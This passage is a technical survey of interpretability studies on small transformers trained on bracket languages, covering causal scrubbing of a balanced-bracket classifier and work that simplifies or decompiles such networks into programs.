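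Large transformers learned the map with at least 99% accuracy for paths with 11 to 16 opening brackets. Huang, Jackson and Lee then trained a much smaller transformer on the 742,900 paths with 13 opening brackets. Its encoder, which reads the whole input, and its decoder, which writes the output one symbol at a time, each had one layer and one attention head. Its accuracy was perfect or nearly perfect in repeated runs.

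For the first output symbol, the decoder's attention to the input, called cross-attention, fell mainly on the positions with the highest level (the depth after each bracket). It then often moved rightward along runs of closing brackets. Opening brackets received no cross-attention, and blocking all cross-attention to them reduced accuracy by only 1.5%. In *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), the same researchers report that linear probes read the level from the encoder's vectors with 84% accuracy.

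These patterns led them to an algorithm they call the scaffolding map. It starts at the peaks, where an opening bracket comes directly before a closing one. From each peak, one marker moves left through the run of opening brackets and another moves right through the run of closing brackets. Both move one step each time the current level drops by one. At every level, the algorithm outputs the brackets at the markers and at any new peaks, from right to left.

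Each step away from a peak lowers the level by one, so the markers and new peaks together cover all the brackets at the current level. For "(()())", the levels are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0:

| Current level | Positions, right to left | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4, 2 | (( |
| 1 | 5, 3, 1 | ))( |
| 0 | 6 | ) |

The result is "(())()", as required. Sorting all brackets by level in this way closely resembles the sweep map, an older description of the zeta map. The new part is using peaks and moving markers to find the brackets at each level.

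The 2025 report states that the algorithm is equivalent to the zeta map, and the 2026 one proves it for paths of every length, with the reversal described above. In terms of brackets, the proof starts with the list that the algorithm reads at level k, which consists of opening brackets with depth k − 1 before them and closing brackets with depth k after them. Each of these closing brackets matches an opening bracket with depth k before it. Replacing each closing bracket with its match keeps the list in the same order, because nothing else on the list lies between the two. The list is then the same as one scan of the usual description, read from right to left.

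The theorem is about the algorithm but doesn't show that the network carries it out. The ablation removed connections that carried almost no attention, so a small effect was to be expected. Huang, Jackson and Lee didn't remove the level information from the encoder to see whether the decoder needed it. The scaffolding map also includes opening brackets, which the decoder mostly ignores.

Huang, Jackson and Lee describe the network as using a "fuzzy" version of the algorithm, citing the imperfect probe results. They also found that small networks could learn different solutions from different random seeds. To test whether the algorithm explains this network, they would have to specify what each part computes, then replace internal values with values from other inputs that should leave the output unchanged if the explanation is right.

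## A causal test of a balanced-bracket classifier

In 2022, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, ran a causal test on a small transformer that classifies bracket strings as balanced or unbalanced. They had already studied the network by hand and formed a hypothesis about what its main parts compute. They randomly swapped internal values between strings wherever, under that hypothesis, a swap should do no harm, and measured how much worse the answers became.

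### The claimed algorithm

The network must recognize Dyck-1. It has three layers with two heads each, and attention is bidirectional. The input is a start token, up to 40 brackets and an end token. The network gives its answer at the start token. This token is at position 0, so the brackets begin at position 1. The researchers number layers and heads from zero, so head 2.1 is the second head of the third layer.

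About 92% of the training data consisted of random strings with an even number of brackets, and the researchers added balanced strings until these made up about 26%. The rest were special cases, such as strings of odd length, and strings that had fooled other networks. The researchers tested their explanation only on the random strings, where the network was right 99.99% of the time. It did poorly on the strings that had fooled other networks, and they expected its behaviour on those to be much harder to explain.

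The claimed algorithm resembles the two-layer recognizer for Dyck-1 in mirror image. The network collects its answer at the left end of the string, and each position looks at the brackets to its right. Let pᵢ be the share of opening brackets among all brackets from position i to the end. A string is balanced exactly when it passes two tests:

- equal counts: p₁ = 1/2
- horizon: pᵢ is at most 1/2 at every position

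The horizon test checks that opening brackets never outnumber closing ones when one reads from right to left. The string "())(" passes the first test and fails the second:

| Position | Brackets from here to the end | Share of opening brackets | Horizon test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 |)( | 1/2 | pass |
| 2 | ))( | 1/3 | pass |
| 3 | )( | 1/2 | pass |
| 4 | ( | 1 | fail |

At one point, Redwood describes the horizon test in reverse, with a share of opening brackets below 0.5 counting as a failure. That version would reject every nonempty balanced string, because the last bracket is always a closing one and the share there is 0.

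According to the researchers, the network divides the work as follows:

1. Head 0.0 spreads its attention over the current position and all later ones, and so computes pᵢ.
2. The MLPs in the first two layers turn the shares into yes-or-no results. At position 1 they test for equal counts, and at every position they apply the horizon test.
3. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 copy the count result from position 1 to the start token.
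4. Head 2.1 collects the horizon results from all positions. Its attention concentrates on positions that fail.

The count result also includes a check that the first bracket is an opening one. This check is logically redundant, because if a string has equal counts and starts with ")", opening brackets outnumber closing ones from position 2 onwards, so the horizon test already rejects it. The network still seems to compute the check separately, in the same heads that carry the count.

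### What head 0.0 computes

Head 0.0 counts by averaging, like the first layer of the hand-written recognizer. It has no causal mask to limit which positions each position can attend to, so it must learn to favour later positions using the position embeddings. At an opening bracket, the head's attention scores hardly depend on whether the other brackets open or close, so its attention weights depend almost entirely on position and the length of the string.

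The researchers also computed what each bracket contributes to the head's output before the averaging. All opening brackets contribute vectors that point in nearly the same direction, wherever they are, and so do all closing brackets. The two directions are almost exact opposites, with a cosine of −0.995 (−1 would be perfectly opposite). If attention is even over the rest of the string, the output is therefore close to

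(2pᵢ − 1) · (h_open − h_close) / 2

where h_open and h_close are the average contributions of the two kinds of bracket. The factor 2pᵢ − 1 equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones, divided by their total. For "())(" it is 0, −1/3, 0 and 1.

This analysis covers only positions with an opening bracket, but these are enough for the horizon test. When the string is read from the right, the share can first rise above 1/2 only at an opening bracket, so a string that fails the test anywhere also fails at one of these positions.

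To see how heads 2.0 and 2.1 use the results, the researchers combined a head's output for one string with everything else the network had written at the start token for other, random strings. The network's average answer showed how strongly that head alone pushed towards "balanced" or "unbalanced". Both heads pushed towards "balanced" on balanced strings. On strings that failed only the count test, head 2.0 pushed towards "unbalanced" and head 2.1 did not, as expected.

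The evidence for the extra check comes from strings with equal counts that start with ")", on which head 2.0 pushed towards "unbalanced".

The explanation fitted other strings less well. Strings such as "())(" start with an opening bracket and have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so they fail only the horizon test. Head 2.0 should have treated them as balanced, but it pushed the classifier towards "unbalanced" for about half of them. Head 2.1 also missed some strings that failed both tests.

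### Which swaps the account permits

Redwood next used causal scrubbing, a method that turns an explanation of how a network works into rules for swapping its internal values. If a head carries only the result of the count test, its output on one string should be interchangeable with its output on any other string with the same result.

The reference string "(())" and the string ")(()" both have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but only the first is balanced. In the simplest version of the account, the output of head 2.0 depends only on whether these counts are equal. If so, researchers can replace the head's output for "(())" with its output for ")(()", and the network should still classify "(())" as balanced. If the head's output also depends on the first bracket, the swap introduces evidence against the correct answer and the loss rises.

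A full run replaces everything at once. For the same reference string, the draws could be:

| Part that contributes directly to the answer | Must agree with "(())" on | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1.0 | equal counts |() |
| Head 2.0 | equal counts | )(() |
| Head 2.1 | horizon test |)) |
| All other parts | nothing | ((() |

The string "()))" has unequal counts, but its shares are 1/4, 0, 0 and 0, so it passes the horizon test. The researchers compare the final answer with the reference string's correct label, without ever running the network on the reference string. They repeat this for 2,000 combinations drawn from 100,000 strings and average the loss.

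Causal scrubbing tests whether the network uses anything missing from the account, which removing a probe's direction does not. It can do this because the swaps scramble everything that should be irrelevant if the account is right. Each replacement is also an output that the network produces on some string, although the combination may never occur on a single string.

### The scores

The loss is cross-entropy with natural logarithms, so a fair guess between two answers costs 0.69. The original network has a loss of 0.0003. As the opposite extreme, the researchers shuffled the network's answers between strings, which gave a loss of 4.30. They report each result as the share of loss recovered,

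1 − (loss after swaps − 0.0003) / 4.30

so 100% means that the swaps did no harm and 0% means that they were as harmful as shuffling the answers. The losses below come with their standard errors:

| Claim | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| None (shuffled answers) | 4.30 ± 0.12 | 0% | 61% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 test equal counts, head 2.1 tests the horizon | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 88% | 88% |
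| Same, with a check that the string starts open ("basic account") | 0.30 ± 0.03 | 93% | 91% |
| Basic account, with the count coming from head 0.0 | 0.55 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| Same, with head 0.0's output given by the formula | 0.53 ± 0.04 | 88% | 87% |
| Basic account, with each position sampled separately for head 2.1 | 0.97 ± 0.06 | 77% | 85% |
| Same, with an adjusted share | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 84% | 88% |
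| Full account: formula for head 0.0 and adjusted share for head 2.1 | 1.22 ± 0.07 | 72% | 82% |

With the starts-open check added, heads 1.0 and 2.0 can no longer take their outputs from strings such as ")(()" when the reference string is balanced. The loss on balanced strings fell from 1.31 to 0.65. For unbalanced strings, the check allows more swaps, because an output from ")(()" can now replace one from a string with unequal counts. The loss there still fell slightly, from 0.25 to 0.18. The improvement on both kinds of string is good evidence that these heads respond to the first bracket.

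In the next, more specific version of the account, heads 1.0 and 2.0 get the count from head 0.0 at position 1, and learn from the token embeddings whether the string starts with an open bracket. When the researchers randomly swapped all other inputs to these two heads, the recovered loss dropped from 93% to 88%, so the heads use some information that this version leaves out.

As a control, the researchers also gave these paths the output of head 0.0 for a random string, which removed the count from them. The score fell only from 88% to 84%. They regard the difference as significant, and it does support a role for head 0.0. But the 88% score is weaker evidence for the claim about the count than it seems, because the score stays high when the count is removed. In the control, head 2.1 still receives the correct horizon result, and the other two heads still receive information about whether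 the string starts with an open bracket.

Replacing the output of head 0.0 with the formula, and randomly swapping the part the formula misses, made almost no difference. So the information that matters for the count seems to lie along the single direction in which opening and closing brackets point opposite ways.

The researchers also had early evidence of a path through head 1.1. This head seems to detect some horizon failures and copy them to position 1, where head 2.0 reads them and shifts the output towards "unbalanced". The path is irrelevant under the more specific account, so the test fills it with random values, which probably explains part of the drop from 93%. If the path exists, the count and horizon tests are also less neatly separated between the heads than in that account.

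### Sampling every position separately

The account of head 2.1 was harder to confirm. Under this account, the head depends only on whether the horizon test passes at each position, so the researchers could assemble its input from up to 40 different strings. For example, at position 7 of a balanced reference string, they could use the vector at position 7 of any string that is long enough and has a share of at most 1/2 from there to the end.

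They made one exception, swapping end-token vectors only between strings that end in the same bracket. They had replaced one position at a time, looked for the swaps that did the most damage, and found that the end-token vector carries information about the last bracket. This restriction improved the loss by about two standard errors.

The test is severe because head 2.1 responds to even one failure. If 2% of the vectors counted as passing the horizon test still contain some evidence of imbalance, a balanced string of 40 brackets has a 55% chance of receiving at least one of them. The scrubbed network's score fell to 77%. Nearly all the loss came from balanced strings, where it averaged 3.61, because the network was classifying them as unbalanced.

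Part of the trouble was the definition of the share. Head 0.0 doesn't ignore earlier brackets completely, as the account had assumed. Call the part of the string before position q the prefix and the rest the suffix. If the head gives the prefix a total weight of b, spread evenly, it computes an adjusted share

p_adj = b · p_prefix + (1 − b) · p_suffix

where p_prefix and p_suffix are the shares of opening brackets in the two parts. The researchers estimated b from the attention pattern for each position and string length. It was always smaller than (q − 1)/n, the prefix's share of the n brackets, so a bracket in the suffix always received more weight than one in the prefix.

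That inequality is enough for correct classification. The share for the whole string is

p₁ = ((q − 1)/n) · p_prefix + (1 − (q − 1)/n) · p_suffix

If the counts are equal, p₁ is 1/2. The prefix and suffix shares then lie on opposite sides of 1/2, or both equal it. The adjusted share averages these two shares but gives the suffix more weight than p₁ does, so it falls on the same side of 1/2 as the suffix share. The adjusted horizon test therefore gives the same result as the original one.

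In "())(", the prefix before position 4 has an open-bracket share of 1/3, and the suffix has a share of 1. With b = 0.3, the adjusted share is 0.8, so the position still fails. The adjusted share would drop to 1/2 only if b rose to 3/4, where the head would give all four brackets equal weight.

If the counts are unequal, the two versions of the test can disagree. In ")))))(", the last position has a suffix share of 1, but with b = 0.6 its adjusted share is 0.4, so it passes the adjusted test. This does no harm, because the count test rejects the string anyway. The disagreement also explains why, in the earlier measurements, head 2.1 often gave no clear signal for strings that ended in "(" but had many more closing brackets than opening ones.

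The score rose to 84% because of the opposite disagreement, in which a position passes the original test but fails the adjusted one. In "((((()", the last two brackets form a pair, so position 5 passes the original test. But the four opening brackets before it raise the adjusted share above 1/2, and the vector at that position can carry evidence of the imbalance to head 2.1. The original account allowed the researchers to insert this vector into a run on a balanced string, but the adjusted account rules that out.

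### A network that always guesses the base rate

When the researchers combined their most specific claims about both tests, the loss was 1.22, roughly the sum of the losses for the two separate accounts. They describe this as recovering 72% of the loss. But one of them later pointed out in a comment that a constant guess does better. Since 26% of the strings are balanced, a model that ignores its input and always gives "balanced" a probability of 0.26 has a loss of

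−(0.26 · ln 0.26 + 0.74 · ln 0.74) = 0.573

This amounts to 87% of the loss recovered, so only the 93% result is clearly better than the constant guess. The three scores of 88% correspond to losses of 0.52 to 0.55, which are within about one and a half standard errors of the constant guess's 0.573. Every version that samples the positions separately is worse.

The scale's zero point is a high loss, 4.30, because the network is very confident. Shuffling its answers makes 39% of them wrong, so the loss on each wrong answer averages about 11, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of around 1 in 60,000. An explanation of the network can therefore remove most of the loss and still leave the network with probabilities that are worse than uninformed guesses.

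In the same comment, the researcher defended the result, arguing that scrubbing preserves the variation in the network's internal values, so a scrubbed network remains very confident and incurs a large loss for each mistake. Reaching a loss of 1.22 therefore still requires a partly correct explanation of the network. The researcher expected that applying a scale and shift fitted to the data would make the scrubbed network's output much better than the constant guess, and conceded that the original table should have included the comparison. Another commenter accepted that such numbers can be useful, but thought that no one else should be expected to care about them without much more justification, including adversarial tests.

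The reported accuracy gives the defence some support. The scrubbed network is right on 82% of strings, whereas always answering "unbalanced" is right on 74%. If one keeps only the network's yes-or-no answers and assigns each a probability of 0.82, the loss is about 0.47, lower than the 0.573 from guessing. The full account therefore preserves information about whether a string is balanced, but by this measure the gain over guessing is modest.

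### What an average loss can hide

A claim can score well because the feature it names is correlated with the one the network uses. The first version of the account left out the starts-open check and still recovered 88% of the loss. The count tests with and without this check disagree only on strings with equal counts that start with ")", which make up about 6% of uniformly random strings of 40 brackets. The Redwood researchers acknowledge that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing. They found the error because their earlier measurements had suggested it, and they expect that their other claims also miss some details. To look for such errors, they suggest running pairs of experiments that differ only in whether they scrub one particular component.

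We also learn little from a high score if the claim is vague. The claim that the whole network computes whether a string is balanced allows swaps only between strings with the same label, and it scores 100%. Critics of causal scrubbing later raised the related problem that a claim about what a single component outputs doesn't constrain how the component computes it. When a task has one obvious algorithm, people can easily assume the test has confirmed it. More specific claims about the inside of the component remove the ambiguity, and the critics agreed that this was a matter of careful use and not a defect in the method.

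More specific claims should make the score worse or leave it unchanged, since they permit more swaps. Two of Redwood's experiments were exceptions. The vector that head 2.1 reads at each position is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the network. The recovered loss rose from 77% to 81% when the researchers drew three of these contributions from one string and the remainder from another. It was 84% when they drew the three contributions from three different strings and the remainder from a fourth.

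The researchers didn't count this as progress. Their explanation is that some vectors contain misleading evidence of imbalance, and mixing contributions from several strings dilutes it. If the contributions are interchangeable one at a time, taking them all from the same string must also be legitimate, and doing so gives 77% again. They propose adding an adversary who can choose any combination of swaps that the account permits, so that an account can't score well through a lucky choice of sampling.

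The later critics stressed another problem, which comes from averaging over strings. Suppose a network has losses of 0.1 and 0.9 on two strings, and after scrubbing the losses are 0.9 and 0.1. The average hasn't changed, so the account recovers 100% of the loss, although the network behaves very differently on both strings. One commenter argued for comparing the outputs of the original and scrubbed networks directly on each string before averaging, because comparing each network separately with the correct labels discards most of the information. The critics noted that Redwood's researchers had also begun to look at the loss on individual strings.

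This problem affects the bracket classifier less than most networks. Its original loss is almost zero, and a loss can't be negative, so improvements on some strings can't offset errors on others. A scrubbed version with the same average loss would have to be right on nearly every string. But two imperfect accounts can have the same average loss and make different errors. Several versions of the account recovered 88%, for example, but they may fail on different strings.

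### A similar classifier in a teaching exercise

ARENA, a training programme for people who want to work on AI alignment, took part of its curriculum from a bootcamp run by Redwood Research. In one exercise, students analyse how a balanced-bracket classifier works. According to arena-in-12-weeks' *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, a third-party guide to the material, this network also has three layers with two heads each, uses bidirectional attention and gives its answer at the start token. Its vectors have 56 numbers, and each MLP has 56 hidden units.

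The heads have similar roles too. Head 0.0 adds up the brackets to the right, head 2.0 responds most to unequal counts, and head 2.1 responds most to horizon failures. Networks trained separately on brackets can differ considerably, so the shared history and matching head numbers make it likely that these two are closely related or identical. This doesn't prove that their weights are the same, so the exercise can't simply count as a replication of Redwood's results, independent or otherwise.

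The guide describes the roles of heads 2.0 and 2.1 as overlapping, based on a plot of 3,604 strings. That plot leaves out strings that start with ")", which revealed the extra check in Redwood's network. The guide also describes the evidence as stronger for the count path than for the horizon path. Redwood's scores follow the same order, with 88% for the detailed account of the count and at most 84% for the credible accounts of the horizon test.

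Most of the evidence in the guide is attention patterns, the vectors that heads write, and estimates of each head's direct effect on the answer. arena-in-12-weeks therefore has students patch head 0.0 as a separate causal check, replacing its output with its output for another string. The exercise also includes optional work on adversarial examples.

Redwood's account predicts which strings should be hard to classify. For example, the string "())(" followed by 36 correctly nested brackets has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, starts with an opening bracket, and fails the horizon test only at position 4. The share of opening brackets from there to the end is 19/37, or about 0.514, so the MLPs have to detect a difference of less than 0.014 from one half. If head 0.0 gives 5% of its attention to the first three brackets, the attention-weighted share falls to about 0.505.

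Moving the same four brackets to the end should make the string easier to classify, because the only failing position is then the last one, where the share is 1. Head 0.0 spreads much of its attention there over earlier brackets, which lowers the adjusted share, but with b = 0.6 it would still be about 0.69. For a network that averaged from left to right, the second string would be harder, because the depth would reach −1 after 39 brackets, compared with 3 in the first string. Comparing errors on such pairs would test both the direction of the scan and the use of shares, which random strings seldom isolate.

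## Replacing a trained network with a simpler model or a program

Another way to test an explanation is to build a simpler model or program from it and compare its answers with the network's. If attention in a bracket network depends on only a few features, a copy that keeps only those features should make the same predictions. If the network carries out a short algorithm, a program that implements the algorithm should match its predictions too. The comparison is informative only on strings where a replacement based on a wrong explanation would give different answers, so the choice of test strings matters as much as the choice of replacement.

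### Copies with simplified attention

Friedman and colleagues made simplified copies of their Dyck-(20,10) networks, whose solution resembled Yao and colleagues' generator. The originals had two layers with one head each and vectors of 32 numbers, and they learned from 200,000 strings. The researchers simplified only the second layer, where the head finds the last bracket still open. They collected its keys and queries on 1,000 training strings and tried three simplifications:

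- Low-rank projection finds the directions in which the keys and queries vary most, keeps their components along the first few directions and drops the rest.
- Clustering sorts the keys and queries into groups of similar vectors and replaces each vector with the centre of the nearest group.
- One-hot attention leaves the vectors alone but gives all the weight to the position with the highest score.

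The keys and queries look much like those of the generator when plotted along the first few directions. A vector's direction depends on depth, and vectors at later positions are longer. A query therefore tends to score highest with the latest key at its own depth. The generator gets the same preference for later positions from a separate term, j/n.

A copy that kept only four of the 32 dimensions made the same prediction as the original network nearly 100% of the time on strings whose pattern of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training with other bracket types. On new patterns, the copy often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. On strings with deeper nesting than in training, the original's accuracy fell to about 75%, and the copies matched it less well than on familiar patterns. Clustering produced similar gaps.

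However, the test set of familiar patterns is unusual. Its longest string had only 30 tokens, because long patterns rarely occur twice in random samples. Friedman and colleagues report that almost all new strings from the training distribution have new patterns, and that results on these strings were nearly identical to results on long strings with new patterns. The four-dimensional copy therefore matches the network poorly even on ordinary strings from the training distribution. String length may explain part of the gap between familiar and new patterns, though agreement was also worse on new patterns of at most 32 tokens.

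The copies lost some of the fine distinctions between depths. Every bracket changes the depth by one, so the depth alternates between odd and even. This odd-even difference is prominent in the keys and queries, and a copy with few dimensions preserves it. When such a copy attended to the wrong position, that position was usually an even number of places from the right one. An eight-dimensional copy reproduced some of the original's mistakes at shallow depths, but it also failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

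One-hot attention matched the original on all the test sets except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. At these depths, the original head sometimes gave the correct bracket the highest score but spread too much weight over others. Predictions based on the one-hot copy would therefore overestimate how well the original network handles deep nesting.

Similar gaps appeared in four-layer networks trained on Java code. Simplifying one head that helps copy earlier words reduced agreement with the original network on repeated words to 75% for Java and as little as 61% for other programming languages. Fitting the projection to more varied strings might narrow such gaps, but the projection could still drop a feature that varies little and matters only in rare cases.

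### Networks trained to be readable

One can avoid approximate copies by training a network that translates exactly into a program. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted a transformer so that every part corresponds to Python code. Each head or MLP reads a fixed set of named variables and writes its result to a new one, instead of adding it to a shared vector. Some heads copy a value from the closest position that satisfies a rule, while others count the positions that satisfy one. Each MLP works as a lookup table. Training starts with mixtures of possible rules and gradually sharpens each mixture into a single rule.

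On the Dyck tasks, these networks label every prefix as a valid string, the beginning of a valid string, or neither. *Learning Transformer Programs* describes a Dyck-2 circuit that copies the previous token, flags a mismatched pair such as "(}" and passes the flag on to later positions. This circuit would catch the error in "({)}" but not the one in "({}}", where every neighbouring pair could occur in a valid string. Other parts of the program have to catch such errors. Automatically removing unnecessary code shortens the Dyck-2 program from 5,406 lines to 733, the Dyck-1 program from 9,975 to 892, and the histogram program from 324 to 160.

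Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained such networks again, with 48 configurations and five seeds for each task. The table gives results for the best ones:

| Task | Single outputs correct | Whole sequences correct |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram | 100% | 100% |
| Dyck-1 | 99.89% | 98.60% |
| Dyck-2 | 99.35% | 95.75% |

Despite its perfect score, the histogram program answers 6 instead of 7 at every position when given seven copies of the token 4. Its code counts the seven matches correctly, but its list of possible answers ends at 6 because no training example required a 7. Lee and colleagues then tested another network of the same configuration on all 335,922 sequences of one to seven tokens from a six-token alphabet. It was wrong on 42 of them, about one in 8,000, and each of those contained a token that occurred six or seven times.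 After the researchers added training examples with these high counts, five retrained networks answered every sequence correctly.

A program can be hard to follow even when each line is readable, because the last step adds up many learned weights. In a related task, the program has to list the tokens from most to least frequent, so [1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4] should give [4, 3, 1], but it returned [4, 4, 1]. It had correctly counted four 4s. For the second position in the answer, however, this count lowered the score of 3 by 8.6 and the score of 4 by only 1.4, which was enough to move 4 ahead of 3, and there is no simple explanation for this in the weights.

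### Rewriting an ordinary network

Huang and colleagues worked with ordinary transformers and converted them into programs after training, a process they call decompilation. Their programming language, D-RASP, is a dialect of RASP that uses softmax. A program starts with two variables. At position i, token(i) is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the entry for the current token, and pos(i) marks the current position in the same way. There are four operations:

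| Operation | Part of the transformer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| select | attention scores | a score for each pair of positions |
| aggregate | attention output | a weighted average of a variable over the positions so far |
| element_wise_op | MLP | a function of the variables at one position |
| project | output matrix | a contribution to the score of each possible output |

The conversion uses the fact that the residual stream is a sum. Before the first layer, the vector at position i is E·token(i) + P·pos(i), where E and P hold the token and position embeddings. Multiplying a query by a key therefore gives four terms:

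sᵢⱼ = token(i)ᵀ A₁ token(j) + token(i)ᵀ A₂ pos(j) + pos(i)ᵀ A₃ token(j) + pos(i)ᵀ A₄ pos(j)

Each term becomes one select operation. The matrix A₁ = EᵀQᵀKE combines the embeddings E with the head's query and key matrices, Q and K. It has one row and one column for each token, so a single entry is, for example, the score for a closing bracket attending to an opening one. The sizes of these matrices don't depend on the size of the network's vectors, whose individual entries usually have no clear meaning.

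The head's output splits in the same way, into an average of tokens and an average of positions. These averages become variables that the next layer can read, and the procedure continues to the last layer. A network with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines. The programs grow quickly because each path through the network has its own variable. With four heads per layer, the program has 56 lines for one layer and 16,201,616 for four.

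Layer normalization doesn't fit this scheme, because it divides the whole vector by a standard deviation that changes with the input. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that a constant can replace the standard deviation in each normalization without changing the network's answers. They prove that if this holds exactly, the program and the network give the same outputs. The assumption rules out a step in several hand-written constructions, including Yao and colleagues' generator, where normalization cancels the division by the number of tokens. A network that had learned this step could use a simple algorithm and still violate the assumption.

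### Cutting the program down

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues give each connection in the network a trainable switch that either keeps the signal or replaces it with a learned constant. They train the switches to balance staying close to the original outputs with using as few connections as possible. They first remove connections between heads and MLPs, then longer paths, and finally individual terms of the attention scores. Removing one connection early eliminates many lines of the program, so they never have to write out the full version.

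The researchers also try to split each MLP into functions of one variable and to replace the remaining functions and matrices with named operations from a library. For example, "k==q" selects the positions where the key equals the query. In the final programs, the library covers 34% of select operations, 30% of project operations and 19% of MLP operations. People have to interpret the other operations from plots of what those operations compute.

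Decompilation succeeds if the program matches the network on at least 90% of random strings of up to 150 symbols. A string counts as a match only if the two agree at every scored position. The final programs matched their networks on an average of 95% of strings. They closely approximate the networks rather than translating them exactly, because the normalization constants, the replacement constants and the split MLPs all come from additional fitting.

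### A program for the most frequent token

One of the tasks was to name the most frequent token in a string. Pruning reduced both the 56-line program and the one with 16 million lines to the same three steps:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits1    = project(inp=a1)
prediction = softmax(logits1)
```

The empty list in the first line means there are no attention scores, so the head attends uniformly. It averages the token variables to get each token's share of the string. Behrens and colleagues used the same shares in their histogram construction. The second line turns the shares into output scores, and the third turns these scores into probabilities. In [A, B, D, D, B, B], B has the largest share, so the answer is B.

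The program has no MLP because this task, unlike the histogram task, doesn't require each position to look up its own token's share. Decompilation gave a program of the same form for the task of finding the majority symbol in strings made from only two different symbols.

Huang and colleagues also trained ten networks from different seeds on each of these two tasks. All 20 generalized to longer strings and yielded programs. On the task with more symbols, the ten pruned networks had seven different sets of connections but all yielded the same program. The program doesn't specify which head or layer performs each operation, so networks with different connections can yield the same one.

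### A program for a bounded Dyck language

For bounded Dyck languages, the network has to mark every legal next symbol, including the end of the string. The shortest program came from a one-layer network trained on Dyck-(1,4):

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits1    = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits1)
```

The first line again uses uniform attention to compute the shares of the start token, opening brackets and closing brackets. The second line uses an MLP to turn these shares into a number for each possible next symbol. The number is positive if the symbol is legal. The third line copies each number to the matching output. The last line converts each number separately into the probability that its symbol is legal, since several symbols can be legal at once.

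According to Huang and colleagues, the MLP in the second line follows three rules:

- "(" is legal if the share of "(" minus the share of ")" is less than four times the start token's share.
- ")" is legal if the share of "(" is greater than the share of ")".
- The string may end if these two shares are equal.

| Read so far | Start token | ( | ) | Legal next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | ( or end |
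| (() | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 | ( or ) |
| (((( | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | ) |
| (((() | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/6 | ( or ) |

After "((((", the difference between the bracket shares is 4/5, exactly four times the start token's share, so another opening bracket is illegal.

This closely matches the hand-written method for measuring exact depth with a start token. The start token also explains how these networks avoided the failure that Bhattamishra and colleagues observed at the depth limit in networks without one. The program needs one layer fewer than the Dyck-1 recognizer because Huang and colleagues trained and tested their networks only on valid strings, where the depth is never negative.

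The four lines look simpler than they are because the MLP contains all the logic specific to brackets, and no operation in the library matched it. The three rules are the researchers' interpretation of the MLP's outputs on 11 sample inputs. The researchers didn't test whether replacing the MLP with these rules would change the answers. As in the Dyck-1 recognizer, the gap between legal and illegal cases shrinks as strings get longer. This may be why the network's accuracy fell from 100% on strings of up to 100 symbols to 98.3% on strings of 101 to 150.

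The networks for Dyck-(1,2) and Dyck-(1,12) used more complicated variants, in which the head weighted opening and closing brackets differently. The MLP can correct for this. For example, if each "(" gets twice the weight of each ")", the MLP has to compare the share of "(" with twice the share of ")". Wen and colleagues' balance condition allows a similar trade-off between attention weights and values.

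These languages have only one type of bracket, so the programs support the hand-written account of counting but don't show how networks handle several types. Those networks might use stack-like attention, separate counts for each level or another method. Checking only random strings is also a weakness, because if few of them reach a depth of 12, a program with the wrong depth limit could still pass the 90% threshold. The faulty histogram program passed every sampled test, and Lee and colleagues could rule out such errors only by checking every short sequence.

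### Where decompilation worked

Huang and colleagues trained networks on strings of up to 50 symbols and counted them as generalizing if they were at least 90% accurate on strings of 101 to 150. They used 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, and tried many network sizes and training settings for each. The table is based on the networks that generalized best:

| Outcome | Algorithmic tasks | Formal languages |
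|---|---|---|
| Generalized, program found | most frequent token; majority of two symbols; three interleaved majorities; sorting; counting from one number to another; copying without repeated tokens; the same in reverse; copying without repeated pairs | Dyck-(1,2); Dyck-(1,4); Dyck-(1,12); only 1s; repeated "10"; 0s, 1s, 0s and 1s in successive blocks, any of them possibly empty; an even number of a's and nothing else; blocks of a, b, c, d and e in order; a's and b's, then one d, then b's and c's |
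| Generalized, no program found | none | Dyck-(1,3); no three 0s in a row; a number of a's divisible by four and nothing else; repeated "abab"; strings of 0, 1 and 2 whose last symbol other than 2 is a 0 |
| Did not generalize, no program found | copying with repetitions; parity; addition | a rule about blocks of odd length; even length with an even number of 1s; difference between the numbers of 0s and 1s divisible by three |

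Decompilation succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of the 14 formal languages on which a network generalized, and on none of the six tasks where no network did. This fits the length-generalization conjecture, which links success on longer strings to the existence of a short program. The successful programs also come from the trained networks, whereas earlier tests of the conjecture relied on a researcher's idea of how to solve the task.

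The link between generalizing and yielding a program was weaker when the researchers trained ten networks from different seeds on each of the eight algorithmic tasks. On the task with three interleaved majorities, none of the ten generalized, but two yielded programs. On reverse copying, eight generalized and nine yielded programs. On copying without repeated pairs, all ten generalized, but only seven yielded programs.

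### Why decompilation failed

Huang and colleagues take the failed decompilations as evidence that networks which don't generalize rely on tangled mechanisms that no short program can describe. Some of their results support this. In one training run on copying without repeated tokens, a late checkpoint was 99.9% accurate at the training lengths but only 81% accurate on the longest strings, and decompilation failed. The finished network reached 99.1% on those strings, and decompilation succeeded. The researchers also pruned the networks that couldn't be decompiled, keeping their original layer normalization, and most still needed a large share of their connections to reproduce their own answers.

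Every failure in the table occurred when the researchers tried to replace layer normalization with a constant operation. The results therefore directly show that this replacement usually works for networks that generalize and usually fails for those that don't. A network can fail this test because its computation is complicated or because it uses normalization for something simple.

The results for the bounded Dyck languages show how hard it is to tell these explanations apart:

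| Language | Layers | Heads per layer | Vector size | Accuracy on 101–150 symbols | Program found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
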